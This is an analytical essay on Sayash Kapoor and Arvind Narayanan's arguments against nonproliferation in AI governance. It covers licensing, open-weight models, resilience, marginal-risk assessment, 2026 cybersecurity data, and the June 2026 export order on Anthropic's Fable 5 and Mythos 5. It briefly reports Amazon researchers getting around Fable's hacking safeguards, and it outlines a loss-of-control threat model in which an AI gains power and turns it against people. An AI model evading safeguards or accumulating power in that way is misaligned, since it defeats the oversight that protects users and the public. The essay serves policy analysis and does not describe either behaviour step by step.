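# Sayash Kapoor's case against nonproliferation in AI governance

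## What nonproliferation means and the view of AI behind Kapoor's objection

Nonproliferation, in AI governance, is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Its supporters borrow the term from nuclear arms control and hope for a similar result, in which only a few organizations can build the most dangerous systems, so governments can monitor them all. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has argued against the idea since 2023. He writes nearly all of this work with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor who shares his position. They think that governments could not enforce such limits for long, that trying to would concentrate power, and that defenses should be placed where an attack would do damage.

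The AI company Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows what the disagreement is about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Software maintainers can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it to find the same flaws first. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it, for defensive work, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical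 severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualified security professionals, with three tiers of access.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan describe Project Glasswing as important but insufficient, and they grant that restricting access might help in the short run. They worry about everyone outside the project. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies run poorly defended systems, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are by their estimate only months behind the best closed ones. A county hospital benefits when Microsoft patches Windows, but the project does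 much less for the hospital's old scheduling software, which no partner maintains. Restricting access protects that software only until someone else releases an equally good model. Anthropic also predicted in its own announcement that such capabilities would spread before long.

### What counts as nonproliferation

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It gives three examples of nonproliferation. Export controls keep a country from buying the chips or software needed to build or run powerful AI. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before building or distributing certain models. A ban on open-weight models forbids developers to publish a model's parameters, because nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

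Kapoor and Narayanan also use "nonproliferation" in a wider sense, for what they call a "mindset". Control over an AI system can sit at several levels, with governments at the top, followed by model developers, developers of applications that run on the models, organizations that deploy the applications, and end users. People with the nonproliferation mindset place control as high as they can. The opposite mindset, resilience, usually places it as low as possible. Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, built up before the harm occurs. Anthropic's decision about Mythos fits the wider sense of nonproliferation, since a developer made it and no law required it.

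Two of their examples show how broad the wider sense is. In the first, a model developer may stop other companies from fine-tuning its model, that is, from training it further for their own purposes, and so keep for itself a decision that those companies could have made. In the second, a chatbot gets access to a user's web search history so that it can judge whether a question has a malicious purpose. Nobody loses access to the model, but the safety decision moves from the user and the deploying organization to a system that applies its developer's central policy, and that system also gains a store of private data. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such measures self-defeating because they give AI systems more autonomy and more access to resources, which people who fear superintelligence should want to avoid.

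The drawback of the wider sense is that the case against licensing doesn't apply to everything it covers. A malicious lab can ignore a licensing law, which is a serious objection to licensing but not to a company restricting the fine-tuning of its own product. Someone could also accept the whole case against licenses and still want the chatbot to see the search history. Kapoor and Narayanan need a separate argument against that access, and theirs is that it breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires.

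### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use "normal" to describe a general-purpose technology that spreads gradually and stays under human control. They deny that it means mundane or predictable, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organizations slowly take up the products and rearrange their work around them. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. On this view, AI's harms and benefits arise when someone deploys it, so governments can act at many points besides the laboratory.

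The rival superintelligence view holds that AI may come to exceed human abilities so far that people could lose control of it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they divide a loss of control into two steps. First, growing capability brings an AI system power, meaning the ability to change its environment. Then the system uses that power against human interests. Holders of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make even a very powerful system act as people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan have little faith in alignment as the main safeguard and would rather block the first step by limiting what a system may access and do. If people can keep capable systems from gaining power, it matters less how many of them exist.

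Kapoor and Narayanan offer this view as the median outcome and exclude military AI from it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Less of this supports the case against nonproliferation than many readers assumed, as an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson made clear in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the 2025 essay and thought its economic forecast fitted much of the evidence, including average growth and unemployment still under 5 percent three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. He disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan on safety. By their account, he pointed to cyber and biological risks and thought AI abnormal enough to justify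 extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

In their reply, they separated the argument about economic effects from the argument about misuse. They forecast slow economic effects because adoption is slow. A firm that wants AI to do its bookkeeping has to find a product, change its routines and satisfy its regulators. An attacker can skip all that, so the danger of misuse depends on how well society has prepared and on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

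So the employment figures of 2026 are no evidence that a model like Mythos would be safe in everyone's hands, and a wave of AI-assisted break-ins would not disprove the economic forecast. The distinction also creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because most defenders are organizations. A hospital must find money and staff before AI protects anything, so the slow adoption that shelters jobs may also delay the defense while attackers move at once. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor advised people to worry less about the speed of capability development, because a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society. That chain is short for an attacker with a working exploit and an unpatched target. Narayanan and Kapoor do now say that the transition will not be smooth by default and that under-defended systems will be at real risk. They propose paying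 for the defense of those systems, which is reasonable only if the money arrives in time.

### The dilemma for policymakers

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the 2025 essay that if AI is on its way to superintelligence, nonproliferation is appealing and possibly even necessary, since governments could monitor the handful of actors who controlled the technology. But they reject that premise, and therefore reject nonproliferation.

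A policymaker who does not know which view is right could do harm with either policy. Confining powerful models to a few licensed companies may help to contain superintelligence if it is coming. But if AI is a normal technology, this makes those companies stronger and leaves everyone else with weaker tools, when the main dangers come from people who use AI for their own ends. (Kapoor and Narayanan mention terrorism, cyberwarfare and attacks on democracy, but think the most common case is profit-seeking that widens inequality.) Encouraging open models, so that many people can study them and defend themselves, helps if AI is a normal technology, but may let loose a system that nobody can control if superintelligence is coming.

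Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that compromise will help a policymaker much, because one remedy concentrates control and the other spreads it. They also doubt that she can calculate the right policy, because AI catastrophe has no past record like the one insurers use to price car accidents, and forecasters' estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They propose that she prefer robust policies, which remain helpful or at least harmless if their assumptions turn out wrong, and avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject. They think transparency rules for developers meet both criteria and licensing meets neither. Licensing can worsen the risks of normal AI, and it restricts what people may build on the basis of a controversial belief.

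Robustness alone cannot explain why Kapoor and Narayanan reject restriction but accept openness, because open model releases also fail the robustness test. The essay itself lists them among the measures that help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Kapoor and Narayanan still recommend such measures, cautiously, and ask policymakers to be ready to change course. The principle about freedom explains part of the difference, because a developer who publishes a model restricts nobody, although people who fear catastrophe will reply that the release exposes them to a danger they never agreed to. The rest of the explanation depends on a factual claim that restriction would not even achieve the containment its supporters want.

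### How the position changed from 2023 to 2026

That factual claim is the oldest part of the position. On 10 June 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*. OpenAI and others had proposed licenses for models above a certain threshold of training compute, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that governments could not enforce licensing and that it would favor the companies already in the lead. They offered little as an alternative, calling for a more diverse group of developers and evaluators and promising ideas about guardrails for open models. By April 2025 they had developed a fuller alternative, resilience, and a general account of AI to support it. They now treated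 licensing as one example of nonproliferation, and they had added the concession about superintelligence.

In a May 2026 essay, they moved from a category to a scale of how "extraordinary" an intervention is. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The scale lets them object less to some restrictions. Voluntary testing of models before release ranks low, and they think that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. In 2025 they had listed export controls on chips among the nonproliferation policies that policymakers should reject. A year later they called the American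 chip controls a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree, though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They still opposed bans on open-weight models and government approval of each release as strongly as before.

Kapoor and his coauthors argued in 2023 that highly capable AI models would be widely available, and by November 2026 they were treating this as a planning assumption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organization called STABL and said they were working on defenses beyond alignment and nonproliferation partly because they expect such models to stay widely available. Their estimate of how much time restriction could gain had also shrunk. In 2023 they allowed that licensing might gain "at most" a few years. In May 2026 they estimated that the frontier was no more than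 a few months ahead of what the public could already use.

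## Why Kapoor expects access restrictions to fail and to concentrate power

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could not contain powerful AI for long. Many organizations have published the complete code, data and training methods for capable models, so a newcomer does not have to steal or rediscover the main techniques. Training still costs money, but even the cost of a leading model is insignificant for a national government or a rich company, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering it for everyone else. Containment would therefore need the agreement of every government that could pay for training, which is more international coordination than any earlier technology has required.

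Within a single country, a licensing law restricts only the developers who comply. To catch the others, a government could monitor the data centers where companies train models, but this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper and moves to smaller sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect each failure to lead to a stricter rule. In their May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a government serious about containment would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to capable closed ones. It would also need continuing authority over which models anyone may release. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop and whether they would, for example, limit researchers' movement between countries.

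That is a slippery-slope argument, and its strength depends on the restriction's purpose. If a government wants to keep a capability from all attackers permanently, one leak defeats the policy and creates real pressure for stricter rules. If it only wants to delay attackers, it can let the restriction lapse once the capability has spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think the comparison with nuclear weapons weakens the case for nonproliferation in AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to replace. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI. They add that nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas new digital technologies with dangerous uses keep arriving. Powers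 that a government takes for AI would therefore probably become permanent, in their view.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and customs officers can at least stop them at a border. Kapoor and Narayanan tolerate chip controls on the grounds that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to protect a lead in innovation. But these controls do not affect models that are already published, and they do not stop foreign customers from using American models over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan also tolerate voluntary testing before release, which is not meant to keep models from spreading.

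### How far public models trail the frontier

In May 2026, they estimated that publicly available capabilities trailed the frontier by a few months at most. Most measurements from 2026 show a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested until then.

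CAISI used a method from educational testing, which assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It estimated each model's ability from results in five equally weighted domains, including cybersecurity and software engineering. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag appeared to be two months.

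The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It had found a lag of about three months in October 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work, so the frontier's lead was not obviously shrinking. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

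So "at most a few months" was too strong, especially for cybersecurity, where the dispute is most pressing. The weaker claim, that the lead is months rather than years, holds on all of these measurements. A supporter of restriction could still object that the measurements were made when few restrictions were in place. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, so tighter control of access might slow the followers down. But the leading open-weight models in these comparisons come from Chinese companies, which an American licensing law would not cover.

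A model that lags behind the newest ones can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that scored highest on its cybersecurity index, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A rule that restricted access to only the newest models would have left that capability publicly available.

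### What restriction would cost

Kapoor and Narayanan think access restrictions would do harm even while they worked. They expect restrictions to reduce competition in the market for models. CAISI's price comparison gives some idea of what a ban on open-weight models would remove. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison does not show how much a ban would raise prices, and the cost of building a frontier model would keep the number of suppliers small under any law.

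Concentration also creates a security problem. When many applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit it in all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the worms of the 2000s, self-copying programs that could spread so far because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. The example is evidence that uniformity is dangerous, but not that licensing produces it, since Windows became dominant without any law to keep rivals out. Licensing would add to the tendency software markets already have to concentrate.

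Some safety research requires deeper access to a model than an ordinary customer gets, and if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have that access. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the 2025 essay that closed models may have an advantage for research on misuse, because a company can watch how people use a model that runs on its own servers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's last objection is that a policy that relies on keeping models scarce is brittle. It fails all at once if someone leaks a model's weights, an adversary learns to train its own, or a technical breakthrough makes training cheap. They compare this to a dam breaking, which does more damage the longer people have relied on the dam. The objection applies to restriction as the main defense, but a government could restrict access and also strengthen hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt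 that it would do both. In their account, the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, so a government that has taken the easier step may not go on to build resilience. This prediction about politicians is plausible, but it doesn't identify a flaw in restriction itself.

### The argument from liberty

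Even a restriction that worked would need a justification. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restrictions that people can reasonably reject. They base this rule on a core principle of liberal democracy, that a government's use of power is legitimate only if the government can justify it. They consider forecasts of AI catastrophe too controversial to justify restrictions, and cite the opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress who, in Kapoor and Narayanan's experience, mostly thought that the government was overstepping its authority on unconvincing grounds.

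They use three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention to apply this principle to particular measures. A precautionary measure may target a harm that never comes or comes in another form, and it is harder to justify when a less restrictive remedy exists. Burdening toolmakers instead of attackers takes a useful tool from the whole public to stop a few people from misusing it. Bypassing normal lawmaking avoids the procedures that hold lawmakers accountable to voters for restricting liberty.

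They cite encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would help criminals evade police surveillance. It put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption source code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

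The encryption precedent is good evidence that code is hard to confine, but weaker evidence that failing to confine AI would turn out well. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the disputes of that decade also established the government's power to control intangible code. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that history is mixed, noting that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after a wave of terrorism with dynamite.

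Supporters of licensing can argue that AI should be treated like drugs and aircraft, which need government approval before a particular product has hurt anyone. Hardly anybody regards that requirement as an assault on liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan cannot reply that advance approval is always wrong, because they speak well of regulation in high-stakes fields in their 2025 essay. They list the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices among the reasons AI spreads slowly in dangerous settings. They also credit the US aviation regulator's 2016 rules for small drones with speeding up adoption, because the rules made clear to operators what the law required.

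They can say that such rules apply to a specific use. A medical device has a stated purpose, and a regulator can test whether it serves that purpose safely. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting where others will deploy it. On this reasoning, the analogy supports licensing a diagnostic tool built on a model, but not the model itself.

A supporter of licensing might object that this doesn't fully answer the reply, and that objection is fair for narrow and dangerous capabilities.

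A regulator doesn't need to foresee every use of a model to test whether it can write working attacks on software, and CAISI already tests models before release under agreements with the major developers. The analogy fails more clearly on enforcement, because a copied file is easier to hide than an unapproved airliner. The reply therefore weakens the argument from liberty but not the argument from enforcement.

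### The order of June 12, 2026

A month after Kapoor and Narayanan published their three marks, the US government imposed a restriction that had all of them. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and on June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable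 can make us all safer*.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs an export license. The legal basis was uncertain, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could argue that access is equivalent to release because users could distill the model, but the rules have not usually treated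 the mere possibility of extraction as a release. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on this point.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

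The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert who read the Amazon paper agreed with the company. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, the firm's founder, described the supposed bypass as ordinary defensive work followed by several manual steps. (Anthropic had sent her the paper and asked for her opinion.)

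Defenders immediately lost both models, including the one Anthropic had reserved for defensive work. In an open letter reported by SC Media, security leaders headed by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked Commerce to lift the order. Moussouris warned that nobody could remove the disputed ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She was partly right, since Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Nobody knows how many flaws went unrepaired in the meantime.

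Commerce eased the order in stages. In a June 26 letter, it allowed named organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

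None of the essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list as their most important, up to August 2026, is about the order, so this paragraph applies their criteria and does not report their verdict. The government acted on a feared harm, put the burden on a toolmaker, and bypassed public rulemaking. The episode shows how much discretion such a power gives the government. One department withdrew a product worldwide within hours, on evidence it had not published, and then chose which organizations would get Mythos 5 back first. Access went first to major firms and government agencies, which is the kind of concentration that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

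The government was also in court with Anthropic over an earlier attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. It did, however, later ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This doesn't prove that Commerce meant to punish Anthropic, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on security or politics.

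A licensing statute could supply that standard, so the June order is poor evidence against one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Congress would have to decide what triggers the power. Hoefer distinguishes a test of incremental risk, which measures what a model adds to the abilities attackers already have, from a test of capability, under which a dangerous ability is enough even if other models share it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would not have triggered the power under the incremental-risk test. It might have done so under the capability test, but nearly every frontier model would also trigger the power under that test. Hoefer still takes the capability test seriously, because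 a government that waits for proof of new danger may act after the capability has spread.

Anthropic complied with the order within hours, which shows that a government can stop a domestic company from serving a model on its own servers. But the order did not apply to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that could find the same flaws and produce the same attack in Anthropic's tests.

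## Defending at the points where harm would occur

Kapoor and Narayanan expect powerful models to spread, so they want protection that still works when an attacker has one. They favor downstream defenses, such as email filters, which operate where an attack would do its damage rather than inside the AI model. They made this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property* and developed it in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

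They reason that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how it is used, and a model often has no information about the use. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into opening a malicious link or giving up a password. An attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, choose targets at a company and write each of them a convincing email about an urgent deadline. Marketers do much the same. The malicious part is the web page or attachment that the email leads to, and the attacker doesn't need to show that to the model. To be certain that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing email at all.

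The defenses that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend work the same way whether a person or a model wrote a malicious message. Email providers scan for suspicious patterns, browsers block malicious sites, operating systems prevent unauthorized access, and employers train their staff to recognize fraud. Engineers have improved these defenses against human attackers for decades.

The example dates from when people mostly asked models for one piece of text at a time. An AI agent that carries out a whole attack, from choosing the target to using the stolen password, has much more context, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. Careful attackers can get around this by dividing the work among several sessions or models, so the argument still holds for them but is weaker for careless attackers.

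The argument is also more about how much usefulness a safeguard in the model would sacrifice than about whether it is possible, as a correction to the 2024 essay shows. Narayanan and Kapoor first treated sexual images of real people, made without their consent, as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They agreed, but added that refusing to generate any nude images is still worthwhile because it sacrifices much less than refusing to write email. By the same standard, a developer could reasonably block other narrow and dangerous requests. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, takes roughly this position, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them.

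Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making misuse harder for casual attackers. They want models to refuse requests for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history afterwards, which they consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives. They have suggested that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That rule would not cover an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware.

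### Measuring what a model adds

If defenses mostly lie outside the model, a policymaker needs to know how much danger a particular release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating this marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. The method has six steps. Here they are with the paper's answers for one case, the use of open models to search for software flaws automatically:

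1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case they range from individual hackers to states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one unrepaired flaw does not expose everything.
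4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that a company could reliably tell attackers from defenders among the users of a closed one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to a new risk. They could use language models themselves, for instance to extend the coverage of existing testing tools.
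6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

Kapoor and his coauthors concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they concluded the opposite about fake intimate images, because users could customize open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. They still thought it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, though they supported action against versions customized for abuse.

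The method made disagreements easier to locate. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not demonstrated an added risk, though this did not make them wrong. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, since users may later remove a model's safeguards through further training.

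Another difficulty arises if regulators compare each model only with those already available, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, would reveal the accumulation, and the method allows one. But the method does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and it cannot cover risks that nobody has yet thought of, as its designers acknowledge.

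### What resilience policy includes

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the knowledge and institutions needed for good defense, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government. The third consists of more direct measures, such as early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth spreads AI and authority over it more widely, through competition, open model releases, broad access for defenders and a variety of regulators.

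They expect the first three groups to help no matter how AI develops. The only part of the program they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control is spreading AI and authority more widely. Someone who fears superintelligence can therefore accept most of the program and reject only that part, which is also the part that conflicts directly with access restrictions.

### The test in cybersecurity

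Kapoor and Narayanan think AI that finds software flaws tends to favor defenders, who can search their own systems first and know them better than an outsider does. As precedent, they cite two older tools: fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which work out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Both tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Because defenders had them too, they became standard defensive tools.

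The precedent is informative, but language models can do more of an attacker's work than these tools can. A fuzzer typically produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the attack. Language models can also do some of that work, as the cheap attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI reported in October show. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede, in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

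The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the official catalog of software flaws gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which made the count, attributes most of the new discoveries to AI. Attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of the new flaws, a share that has stayed stable, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

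That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stable share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck has counted 1,363 so far in 2026. The total also grew partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue official flaw numbers, so the people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, never divide the number of exploited flaws by the total.

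Google's analysts, who use a narrower count of exploitation, also found an increase. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The number that attackers exploited before a fix existed rose less, from eight a month to 11. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

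So exploitation is growing, though more slowly than discovery. This fits the claim, also made by a VulnCheck researcher in July, that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. But these figures don't measure the damage done, and we can't tell from them how many attacks would have happened if access to models had been tighter or looser.

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. In early November it listed 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total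 findings had grown by almost 12,000 since early September, while its count of fixes had grown by 15.

The figure of 217 understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger also omits what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has some interest in a harsh verdict. Still, 629 is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

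Human time is the main constraint. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the checking to people who are often already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six were of low severity.

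This evidence complicates both positions. Restricting access gains time, but that time is useful only if people repair software during it, and repairs to open-source code have been slow. Wider access would add to the backlog of reports and let more attackers look for the same unrepaired flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan propose rewarding experts who find and report flaws in a wider range of systems, but the 2026 record suggests that funding the people who check reports and write repairs would now do more good.

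### Biology

Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment, and practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory. In their 2026 essay, they therefore call for better screening of synthetic biology orders, such as made-to-order DNA, and for tracking who has access to dangerous materials. They also propose that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defenses. These measures would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

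Such measures are themselves a kind of nonproliferation, applied to materials. This fits the rest of their argument because a supplier can withhold a physical sample, unlike a file already on the internet.

The argument requires stronger evidence on how much AI helps a novice. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves criticized one of these, by OpenAI, for testing only the search for information and ignoring whether AI could help someone acquire a laboratory and supplies. That criticism is right, and it also makes the result less reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the need for practical skill as one of the obstacles, but neither study can show how much a model of late 2026 would help a beginner whose experiment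 keeps failing.

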